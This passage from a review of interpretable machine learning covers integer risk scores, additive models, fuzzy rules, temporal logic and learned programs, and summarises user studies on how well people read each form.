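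On telephone marketing data, rounding turned every weight into zero, so the score gave everyone an 11.9% chance of opening an account. Since 11.3% did open one, the score's calibration was excellent, and a designer who checked only calibration would miss that the score could not distinguish between people.

Rounding caused only part of these losses. When the standard method cuts a model to five features, it also shrinks the weights it keeps, which biases them before any rounding. The harm also varies. On breast cancer data, three traditional methods ranked patients about as well as the direct search did (AUCs of 0.832 to 0.846, against 0.843), but had calibration errors of 8.5% to 16.2%, against 5.0% for the direct search.

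### Searching for whole-number scores

The direct search treats the card itself as the thing to optimise. Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, looks for the whole-number points that minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of features used),

where sᵢ is the total for case i, including the constant, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the true outcome. The first part is large when a score is confidently wrong. The second charges a small price, C₀, for each feature. The designer can add other requirements, such as a maximum number of features.

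Trying every card is impractical because, with the 113 yes/no features in the mushroom data, there are about 14 trillion ways to choose five and give each a non-zero number of points from −5 to 5. RiskSLIM instead divides the possible cards into groups. For each group, it calculates a limit that no card in the group can beat. It discards the whole group if this limit is worse than the best card found so far. To make the limits quick to calculate, it replaces the curved loss function with straight pieces that never lie above it.

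When no groups remain, the best card found is provably the best that the requirements allow. If that card predicts badly, the designer knows that the requirements are too strict. If a card made by rounding predicts badly, the rounding could just as easily be the cause. The proof can take a long time. RiskSLIM completed it within 20 minutes for the mushroom and breast cancer data, but for a set of spam emails a gap of 27.8% remained between the best card and the limit after that time.

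FasterRisk skips the proof to run faster. It first finds a good model with few features and decimal weights, then collects other models that fit almost as well with different features. It turns each model into a card by trying a range of multipliers and rounding the weights one after another, keeping the loss low at each step. The reader sees only whole numbers, because the multiplier affects only the table that converts totals into risks. Two of the resulting cards for breast lesions had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on new cases, but one subtracted two points for an oval shape, while the other ignored oval shape and added a point for an age of 45 or over. A doctor can choose between such cards on medical grounds with almost no loss of accuracy.

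*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) continues the work on direct search. It aims to rank cases well, and its mushroom card has six questions and totals from −5 to 2. With any method, the designer should check that more points never mean a lower risk. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) formally requires this because readers would see a violation as an inconsistency. Ustun and Rudin found rounded scores that violated this requirement, with observed risk falling in some places where predicted risk rose.

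### Easy sums and hard conditions

Adding even small whole numbers may be too much work at a hospital bedside. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, argue that adding terms such as +5 and −3 under time pressure makes mistakes more likely, so their method, AgentScore, gives every condition one point. They showed 18 clinicians pairs of scores from AgentScore and FasterRisk and told them to assume equal accuracy. In 71% of the comparisons, the clinicians judged the one-point checklist easier to use at the bedside. They did not apply the scores to patients, so their error rates are unknown.

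The one-point checklists also predicted slightly better, with an average AUC of 0.71 over eight hospital tasks, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. The likely reason is their richer conditions, which a language model proposes and a program tests on patient data. An older checklist method that also gives one point per condition, but can only choose from a fixed list, averaged 0.62. A checklist can also implicitly give a measurement more weight by using it in more than one condition. AgentScore's checklist for cystic fibrosis gives one point if a measure of lung function is at most 50% of the predicted value and another if it is at most 30%. A patient at 25% gets both points, which are enough on their own to count as high-risk.

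Readers can use a points-based scorecard only if they can tell whether each condition holds. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) learned scorecards that approximate image classifiers. A group of similar image regions, such as bus windows or wheels, earns points if it covers enough of the picture. One photo of a school bus earned 14 points where 5 were needed, while an ambulance earned 2 for its wheels. Thirty people used the cards to predict the classifiers' answers for 24 photos and were right on 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for perfect use of the cards. The test was hard because the photos included many look-alikes. Participants' confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy.

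### One curve per feature

In a linear model, each extra year of age has the same effect. If the youngest and oldest borrowers default most often, no single weight for age can state that. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

g(expected outcome) = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each function f depends on one feature, so the designer can plot it as a curve. The link function g relates the sum of these functions to the outcome. For a yes/no outcome, g is usually the logit, so the logistic function converts the sum into a probability. To predict an applicant's outcome, the reader finds the height of each curve at the applicant's value, adds the heights and applies the logistic function.

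In practice the curves often consist of steps, so each plot can be written as a short table of points. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that such a model can be rewritten as a decision tree with at most one level per feature. The tree may be far larger than the additive form. With six features of five steps each, the additive form needs 30 numbers, but a tree that separates every combination has 15,625 leaves (5⁶).

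Curves can't express "A or B but not both" either, because a curve over a yes/no feature has only two values, which makes it equivalent to a weight. Some additive models therefore include terms for pairs of features. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes a study of pneumonia risk in which such a model predicted about as well as uninterpretable methods and was easier to check and debug. But the reader has to consult a grid or surface for each pair. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), whether people can still work through an additive model by themselves depends on its interactions and link functions.

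Plots can also be hard to read. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out that much research assumes people can understand any one-feature curve they see, although learning methods sometimes produce very complicated ones. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people how demanding they found such curves, using 144 plots. The number of kinks (local highs and lows) predicted the answers well enough to serve as a simple measure. Limiting kinks is therefore sensible, though people may not use a curve more accurately just because it feels easier to read.

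A reader may also assume that every bump in a curve reflects a real pattern. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the set of additive models that fit the same data almost equally well, and lets experts browse and change the curves within it. If a dip in the default rate at age 52 disappears in other models of similar accuracy, the bank has little reason to explain or keep it.

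### Words with graded meanings

A rule with the condition "income is below 20,000" treats 19,999 and 20,001 differently. Fuzzy rules avoid this abrupt change by using words that apply to a degree between 0 and 1. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) defines each word with four numbers, a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d. The degree is 0 up to a, rises linearly to 1 at b, stays at 1 until c and falls linearly to 0 at d. For "low income", a and b could both be 0, c could be 15,000 and d 25,000. An income of 18,000 is then low to degree 0.7, because it lies three tenths of the way from c to d.

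To apply "if income is low and debt is high, refuse", the reader works out both degrees and combines them, often by taking the smaller. If the smaller is 0.4, because this applicant's debt is high to degree 0.4, the rule applies to degree 0.4. Other rules may apply to other degrees, so the reader also needs to know how the system gets a single result from them. Fuzzy rules are easy to read aloud, but predicting their output in a borderline case is harder than with ordinary rules.

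They can also mislead a reader who understands every word. A system can improve its accuracy by tuning the four numbers. Suppose it moves the upper limits for "low income" to 50,000 and 60,000 because that fits past defaults better. The rule still reads "if income is low, refuse", but an income of 45,000 now counts as completely low. An officer who takes the word in its ordinary sense will expect an approval. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues report that this often happens with ANFIS, a well-known method that tunes fuzzy rules as if they were a neural network. *FRULER* (2015) warns that some systems define each word separately for every rule, so that "low" has several meanings in one rule set.

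Such words fail the standard set out in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), which is that a word's formal definition should match what a person infers from reading it. Designers try to preserve this match with constraints. *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* (2008) lists the usual ones: the words should be few and clearly different, each should be fully true of some value, neighbouring words should overlap, and every value should belong noticeably to at least one word. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) describes an index of how far tuning has moved a word from its original shape.

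Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues store the numbers that define each word as a series of upward steps, so that tuning cannot put "medium" above "high". With this safeguard, tuning raised average accuracy on ten data sets from 76.9% to 79.7%, but one artificial data set accounts for most of the gain. Two ordinary tree-learning methods averaged 81.8% and 83.6%. Tuning could also still change what a word means, for example by extending "low" income to 60,000. Even the untuned definitions can surprise a reader, because they come from the data. "Low" is fully true of the bottom fifth of values, so a bank with wealthy customers might call 80,000 a low income. The designer should print the range next to the word.

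### Rules and weights in the hands of readers

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people understand rules or weights better. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two in a study of 340 people recruited online. Participants studied a neural network that classified either mushrooms as edible or poisonous, or wines as good or poor, from up to six measurements. They saw the classes labelled only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that they could not draw on prior knowledge. One group saw weights, another saw rules as a decision tree, and a third saw a mixture. The trees were two or three levels deep, and the weighted sums had three or six features.

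Each person first predicted the network's output for 40 cases (forward simulation) and learned the right answer after each one. They then had 40 cases in which to change one measurement, by as little as possible, so that the output would flip (counterfactual simulation), this time without feedback. The explanation was in view for some cases and hidden for others. The clearest differences between the two forms were these:

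| Data and task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, prediction with the explanation in view | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine, prediction with the explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Wine, changing the output | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, and neither did the size of the explanation. Neither form was clearly better for changing the output on mushrooms. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees suited the mushroom data because its patterns are less linear and its tree was slightly smaller.

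In an earlier round, 24 students thought aloud as they used the two forms. With weights, some multiplied and added roughly, ignoring small terms. Others skipped the arithmetic and remembered only that, say, high alcohol pushes towards Type 2. With a tree, students followed the path from the top. When they could not see the tree, they tried to recall each question and threshold in turn, and sometimes took a number from the wrong branch. To flip an output, students with weights either calculated the change needed or guessed it from their sense of which features mattered. Students with a tree moved a value across a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the path. With either form, some repeated a change they had made before.

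Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these seven strategies into a computer model of the reader, CoXAM. It has a memory in which facts fade unless the reader uses them, a process that turns evidence into a choice, and a component that selects the strategy with the highest value of

V = U − γT,

where U is the chance of success, T is the expected time and γ is how much the reader minds spending time. After adjustment to each participant's answers, the model reproduced average accuracy to within about 2 percentage points for prediction and 5 for changing the output. Because the comparison used the same participants, it doesn't show how well the model would predict new readers. In its simulations for wine, remembering the direction of each feature gave 73.3% accuracy and rough arithmetic only 48.1%, which would explain why people did so well with the weights out of sight.

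The simulations also cast doubt on the most striking result, the 26.8% for rules on wine. Both explanations only approximated the network, agreeing with it on 90% of the test cases. When a simulated reader who could see the tree moved a wine's value across a threshold, the tree's output flipped 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2%. Many participants may have read the tree correctly and failed because its thresholds were in the wrong place. If the tree itself had made the decisions, their scores could have been much higher.

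The study excluded 300 people, nearly half of those who tried to take part, because they failed questions about how to read the screen and the explanations. The results therefore probably overstate how well the general public would do. The tutorial for weights included a tip to focus on features with large contributions, but the tutorial for trees had no similar advice. Participants always tried changing the output second, after they had practised prediction.

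The study did not test point scores or curves, which is its main gap for someone choosing a form. Its weights had decimals, and participants had to multiply them by measured values, which is harder than adding the points for CHADS₂. The results support using a tree or rules when features act in combination and the reader can keep the page in view. When the features' effects are mostly additive and the loan officer works from memory, a short point score is probably the better choice, provided that the score itself determines the decisions and the designer has tested it on loan officers.

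## Rules about relations, time and procedure

Rule sets, trees, tables and scores describe one case at a time through a fixed list of features. The rule "refuse if the applicant's guarantor has defaulted" concerns two people, so a system can learn it in one of these forms only if the designer has already added "guarantor has defaulted" as a feature. Some patterns would need a separate feature for every pair of people or every month, and for others no fixed number of features is enough. The musical rule against parallel fifths involves both a relation and time, because it applies to any two voices and compares two successive moments. Logic programs, temporal logic and short programs can state such patterns directly.

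### Definitions that refer to themselves

A logic program consists of clauses, each of which gives conditions under which a relation holds. Two clauses are enough to define an ancestor:

```
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).
```

The capital letters stand for any person, ":-" means "if", and the comma between conditions means "and". X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y.

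Suppose Ada is Ben's parent, Ben is Cleo's parent and Cleo is Dan's parent. To find out whether Ada is an ancestor of Dan, the reader applies the second clause with Ben as Z and then has to check whether Ben is an ancestor of Dan. The reader applies the clause again, with Cleo as Z, and then has to check whether Cleo is an ancestor of Dan. Cleo is, by the first clause, because Cleo is Dan's parent, so Ada is also an ancestor of Dan.

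Like the last-letter program, this one relies on recursion. Without it, covering ten generations would take ten clauses with 55 conditions in total (1 + 2 + … + 10), and these still wouldn't cover the eleventh generation. A table with one row per person would need a column for every possible ancestor, and would have no column for anyone added to the records later.

Cropper and colleagues describe this as the difference between learning functions from tables, as most machine learning does, and learning relations. They also write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language, and cite experiments by Muggleton and colleagues, whose participants already knew this notation from Prolog. Even the ancestor program can be misread, because "parent(X, Y)" doesn't show which of the two is the parent. A reader who guesses wrong will get every answer backwards. Naming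 the relation "is_parent_of" would prevent this.

### Order in time

Suppose the bank must send a reminder after every missed payment, in the same month or later. If the records have a column for each month, a rule set that detects violations needs one rule per month, such as "if the customer missed a payment in month 9 and the bank sent no reminder in months 9, 10, 11 or 12, report a violation". A year of records takes 12 rules with 90 conditions in total, and two years take 24 rules with 324.

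Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state the policy for any number of months as G(missed → F reminder). Its formulas describe traces, which are sequences of steps with a list of the facts that are true at each one. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G x | x is true now and at every later step |
| F x | x is true now or at some later step |
| X x | x is true at the next step |
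| x U y | y is true now or at some later step, and x is true at every step before that |

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give an example for a delivery robot, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). It translates piece by piece:

- "G" means "at every step".
- "pickup →" means "if the robot picks something up".
- "X" means "then, starting from the next step".
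- "¬pickup U deliver" means "it picks up nothing else until it makes a delivery, which it must make eventually".

A pickup followed by a delivery satisfies the formula, but two pickups followed by one delivery do not. A pickup and a delivery in the same step do not satisfy it either, because X requires the delivery to come later.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits, so G[0,10](speed < 2) means that the speed stays below 2 from time 0 to time 10. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote a formula that another system learned from data:

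(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where

- φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

In words, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y must be at least 3.31 from time 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must fall below 10.54 at some point between times 473 and 491. The translation is exact but of little use to a reader who doesn't know what z, v_y and y measure or why time 470 matters.

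### Can people check a robot's rules?

Researchers often describe temporal logic formulas as readable. Raha (2022), for example, calls LTL formulas "typically easy to interpret by human users". Siu and colleagues searched for papers on temporal logic and interpretability from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made such claims. Three cited social science research in support, but none of the 25 had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

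Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's moves. To win, blue had to bring a flag back to its home area and avoid the red players, who stood still. Participants had to judge whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, at least one such plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and was paid for each correct answer.

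Participants were right in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the formulas were valid (they guaranteed a win).

Participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were right more often than not about valid formulas, but wrong more often than not about formulas that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found a winning plan, without checking whether any permitted plan could lose. In a safety check, wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous mistake because it means approving rules that allow failures.

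The experiment presented formulas in three formats: raw symbols, indented English text and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Complexity made no significant difference either, but the formulas covered a narrow range (17 to 49 symbols, nested two to four levels deep), and participants tended to make slightly more errors on the more complex ones.

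Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but their familiarity did not help them notice their own errors. Participants in general were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those familiar with formal methods were highly confident either way.

In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples would help. The 55 participants judged ten cases from a similar game as either "valid" or "invalid". Some had to draw three permitted winning paths before they could answer "valid", or one permitted losing path before they could answer "invalid". Others did the same with software that rejected any path that broke the formula. A control group answered without drawing paths.

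| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with fewer than 20 people in each group and a single session, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but too low for most practical safety checks. The 65% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45% because the formulas and the number of possible answers changed.

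Drawing paths may also have led participants to look at the wrong evidence, since three winning paths do not show that every path wins. When the formula was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and check whether the formula allowed it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such counterexamples, or having software find them.

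Participants in both experiments had a harder task than forward simulation. A reader can apply a formula to one case by checking a single path, but has to rule out every losing path to confirm that the formula guarantees a win. With four possible moves per step, a 30-step game has about 10¹⁸ sequences of moves. Low scores on this task don't show that people can't apply a temporal formula to a single trace.

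### How people misread temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to decide whether a trace satisfied an LTL formula, to describe formulas in English and to write formulas from English descriptions. The questions were about a panel of coloured lights or a locomotive. When describing formulas, 57 students were wrong 23% of the time and 29 researchers 15%. When writing them, the students were wrong 47% of the time and the researchers 28%. A later class of 11 students, who explained their reasoning aloud, were wrong 24% of the time when describing formulas and 47% when writing them.

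The same order of difficulty appears in Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

| Group | Matching a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on an autonomous agents course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
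| 24 researchers, mostly from a symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded systems students who had only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on that course after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so the rows do not rank them. Matching a trace is a forward simulation task, and even the beginners got 73% of those questions right. Readers can therefore often apply a short temporal formula to a given case.

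Many of the errors came from "until". In LTL, x U y requires y to happen eventually, but about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 in the later class accepted traces in which it never did. Others thought that x must stop when y begins, although the formula leaves open what happens to x once y is true. Ordinary English encourages both ideas. As Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eventually, Understanding*, if a motor is on until the robot arrives, people expect it to switch off at that point, but a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full may stay there afterwards.

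Some readers also added an "always" that was not in the formula. "Red → X X X Red" means that if the red light is on at the first step, it is on again three steps later, but they described it as a rule for every step. In eight answers, readers described G(Red → (X ¬Red ∧ X X Red)) as a light that blinks forever. A panel that stays dark also satisfies this formula, because the condition "if red is on" is never met.

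In a common writing error, fourteen people in the later study translated "red is on exactly once" as F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that red is on at some step and off at every later step. A light that goes on, off, on and then off for good satisfies this formula, because red stays off after the second time it comes on. The correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also requires red to be off at every earlier step.

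English keywords did not remove the difficulty. One version of the notation used "after" for X, and some students put it between two clauses, as in an English sentence. The software accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning from the English one. Greenman and colleagues changed the keyword to "next_state" for the following class, and the data suggest that this helped.

Writing formulas is harder than reading them partly because English leaves out much that a formula must include, such as "always" or what may happen before an event. The most frequent writing error in 2022 was a missing G, the operator for "always". A reader starts with a complete formula, and a loose paraphrase of it can be accepted as correct. Someone who translates "Red U Green" as "red is on until green is on" gives an acceptable answer whichever meaning of "until" they have in mind, so the scores for describing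 formulas probably overstate understanding. The difficulty of writing matters less for learned rules because the system writes them, but a person who wants to correct a learned formula still has to write one.

### Who benefits from a formal meaning

A formal meaning guarantees exactly one right answer to whether a trace satisfies a formula, and a program can work it out. That is enough for a machine checker, but people won't necessarily reach the same answer. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z still used everyday habits of reasoning to interpret it. Siu and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop calling formal specifications inherently interpretable, and the evidence supports this, at least where the reader has to approve a system's behaviour.

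The main reply is that better training and tools can close the gap. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents the LTL Tutor, which builds its exercises from known misreadings. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the correct formula is G(e → F h). The tutor creates wrong options by removing the G, removing the F or replacing the G with F. A learner's choice therefore suggests what they misunderstood, and if they repeat one kind of error, the tutor explains it and gives them more exercises on it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. That figure shows that the exercises find errors, but it doesn't measure how much users improve.

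Tools can also use a formula's formal meaning to find examples for the reader. *STL Debugger*, a program described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates examples of what a formula allows, so that the person who wrote the formula can compare them with what they intended. The project's users, who had backgrounds in logic, found it helpful in their own work, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

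The evidence is stronger for PICK, a tool that Prasad, Austen and colleagues present in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. A language model turns a description into several candidate formulas. PICK then computes traces that some candidates accept and others reject, and asks the user which traces are acceptable. For "red is on exactly once", it could show a trace in which the red light goes on, off, on and then stays off. A user who rejects that trace votes against a formula that wrongly accepts it, without reading the formula. In the LTL study, people with almost no knowledge of the logic did as well as trained participants. They needed a median of 8 to 13 judgements, depending on the problem.

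Users make mistakes in these judgements too. In early trials on text patterns, PICK removed a candidate after one vote against it, and many participants eliminated every candidate. This happened less often after Prasad and colleagues raised the limit to two votes. In Roy and Huang's method, users also judge traces that some formulas accept and others reject, but a single conflicting answer eliminates a formula. In tests, the method found all 36 target formulas, with fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. A program stood in for the user and judged every trace correctly, so the tests didn't measure how well the method handles human errors.

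These tools do more to help people avoid reading the formula than to make it legible. A person can choose the right formula with PICK and still be unable to explain it. The method also depends on the user knowing which behaviour is acceptable. That is reasonable when someone is specifying what a robot should do, but a system that learns from data may find a pattern nobody expected. The user can't then reject a trace just because it looks wrong, since the formula has to match the data. Software can still display traces that the learned formula allows and traces that it forbids, so that the user can compare them with real cases.

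### Programs as learned rules

A program can state a procedure, with steps that repeat and values that change along the way. The bank could have this one for unpaid debts:

```
stage = 0
while the debt is unpaid:
    send a reminder
    wait 30 days
    stage = stage + 1
    if stage = 3: refer to collections and stop
```

Every line of the program is easy to read, yet a customer who pays on day 70 still goes to collections on day 90, because the program checks the debt only at the start of each round. A reader has to trace the program for such a customer to notice the error. A machine checker given the formula G(paid → ¬referred) would find the case immediately. Temporal formulas therefore complement programs, since a short formula can state what a longer procedure must never do.

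Much of the work on learned programs comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and in most recent systems it is a neural network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 88 works on interpretable policies, the most common way of explaining such systems. Of these, 34 describe an existing policy with a simpler surrogate and 54 learn a readable policy directly. Programs are one form these interpretable policies take. One method repeatedly improves a neural network by trial and error and then finds a program that imitates it.

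*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns scheduling programs that combine readable concepts with linear models. Its analysis shows that deeper programs can perform better, but, as in other rule languages, large programs are hard for people to understand, so the experiments limit the depth to four. That limit comes from earlier work on such programs rather than from a test of readers, so a different depth, such as two or six, could suit a factory's planners better.

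Evidence that people understand these policies is scarce. *DiPRL* (2026), another method for learning policies as programs, leaves for future work whether its programs are easier to interpret. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) gives cost as one reason for avoiding human studies. It trains small programs to imitate expert neural networks, then compares them by automatic measures meant to reflect how easily a person could simulate them. The results agree with earlier user studies and show that a more interpretable policy need not perform worse, and that no single form best balances interpretability and performance on every task. Such measures make it easy to compare many policies, but they can't replace a test on readers. Bastani and colleagues did test students on a pole-balancing policy, but in the form of a tree and a rule set rather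 than a program.

A language model can also search for programs. It writes candidates, another program scores them on data, and the model revises the best ones. AgentScore, which produced the one-point hospital checklists, finds its conditions in a similar way. Because language models learn from human code, the results usually have familiar names and layout, but the programs can still be wrong. Prasad, Austen and colleagues print two patterns that GPT-5 wrote in 2025 to check dates in the order day, month, year. The shorter one puts the month first, so it rejects 25-12-2026. The longer one, meant to exclude impossible dates, accepts "29" on its own because of a misplaced bracket.

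Prasad and colleagues ran experiments with text patterns and with rules for who may access a file or service. They found that people identified the right pattern or rule significantly more often by judging examples than by inspecting the candidates themselves. A designer who gives people a learned program should therefore supply worked examples with it, including cases where a plausible misreading would give a different result.

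## Choosing and naming the concepts that rules use

Whatever form a rule takes, its length depends on the concepts it can use. For example, a single condition on the "number of warning signs" can replace the bank's 252 rules. The loan officer then has to learn what counts as a warning sign, and will misapply the rule if they get that wrong. Adding a concept moves part of a rule's content into a definition, so it helps only readers who know the definition or can learn it.

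### One relation in three vocabularies

Suppose a system has records of fathers and mothers and learns what a grandparent is. With no other concepts, it needs four clauses:

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), father(Z, Y).
grandparent(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), mother(Z, Y).
grandparent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Z), father(Z, Y).
grandparent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Z), mother(Z, Y).
```

If the system can invent a concept, three shorter clauses will do:

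```
grandparent(X, Y) :- p1(X, Z), p1(Z, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
```

A person who works out what p1 means can rename it:

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
parent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
parent(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
```

The first version has four clauses, each with three relation names and six variables, which makes 36 symbols in total. The versions with p1 and "parent" each have 21 (9 + 6 + 6). Symbol counts therefore don't show whether readers will recognise a concept at once or have to decode it.

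Defining the concept takes 12 symbols, so it saves space only if the rules use it enough. These are the counts for four family relations:

| Relation | Spelled out | With an invented concept for "parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |

Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, call an invented concept useful if it allows a smaller solution than any possible without it, and necessary if the rule language contains no solution without it. For example, defining the grandparent relation in at most three clauses without recursion requires an invented concept. Inventing concepts also helps the learning system, because its search time often depends on the size of the smallest solution. In their experiments, invention greatly improved learning where it was useful and did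 little harm where it was unnecessary, but these results do not show whether it also helps readers.

### What readers did with unnamed concepts

Muggleton and colleagues tested this in 2016, measuring comprehension by how accurately people apply a definition to new cases. They recruited 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in Prolog. Each student saw definitions of the four relations in the table, with the letter p in place of the relation's name. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" and a family tree with first names, while others saw q1 and q2 in place of the words and two-letter codes in place of the names. For every student, two of the four definitions used the invented concept p1 and the other two were spelled out without it. Students answered seven questions about each relation, such as whether p holds between Bill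 and Bob, and tried to give p a meaningful name either before or after the questions.

Average scores were higher with ordinary words on all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather. The invented concept, p1, had no consistent effect. It came closest to helping with great-grandparent, where it cuts the definition to a quarter of its length. Among students who had meaningless names and did not have to name the relation until afterwards, those given p1 averaged about 1.6 more correct answers out of seven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

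Students who could say what a relation was did much better than those who named it wrongly:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (of 7) | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who had to think of a name first scored no better in general, so this doesn't prove that finding a name helps. More likely, those who understood the definition could both name it and use it. The ancestor relation was the hardest although its definition is fairly short, probably because it is recursive.

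The experiment always called the invented concept p1, never "parent", so it did not test the version that a designer would most want to use. The printed program for grandfather with p1 also appears to contain a mistake. It requires X to be a p1 (parent) of Z and Z to be the father of Y, so it also includes grandmothers. If students saw this version, some of the 46 wrong names for grandfather may have been accurate descriptions of what they read.

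### A relation that people could use but not find

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues asked whether people can apply a learned relation they can't discover themselves. They disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. Fathers and mothers became two reactions, q1 and q2, between substances with codes such as "aa", and "grandparent" became "exothermic" (heat-releasing).

The participants were 43 cognitive science students with a good background in Prolog and logic. Twenty-two of them studied examples of exothermic and non-exothermic pairs and tried to state the rule. Thirteen wrote something down, and only one was right. This group then answered seven questions, saw the four clauses that Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had learned, and answered seven more questions of the same kind. The other 21 students did an unrelated task and then went straight to the clauses.

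| Group | Score from examples alone (of 7) | Score with the learned clauses (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Went straight to the clauses | – | 4.33 |

The first row leaves out the student who found the rule, but including that student's full marks would raise 1.76 only to 2.0. Practice can't explain the improvement either, because students who went straight to the clauses also scored far above 1.76.

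*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes this as the first experimental demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The scores support that description but are weaker evidence of how much the clauses helped. Guessing every answer would give an average of about 3 out of 7 (five questions were true-or-false and two had four options), so many students must have chosen "don't know" when they had only the examples. Part of the gain may have come from students being more willing to answer.

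The result is also hard to generalise because it concerns one small relation and readers who could already read Prolog, and the clauses they saw contained no invented concept. Everyone present knew the relation by another name, so the unfamiliar vocabulary probably caused much of the difficulty in finding it. A scientific discovery may have no familiar name to recover.

### Concepts that save the reader steps

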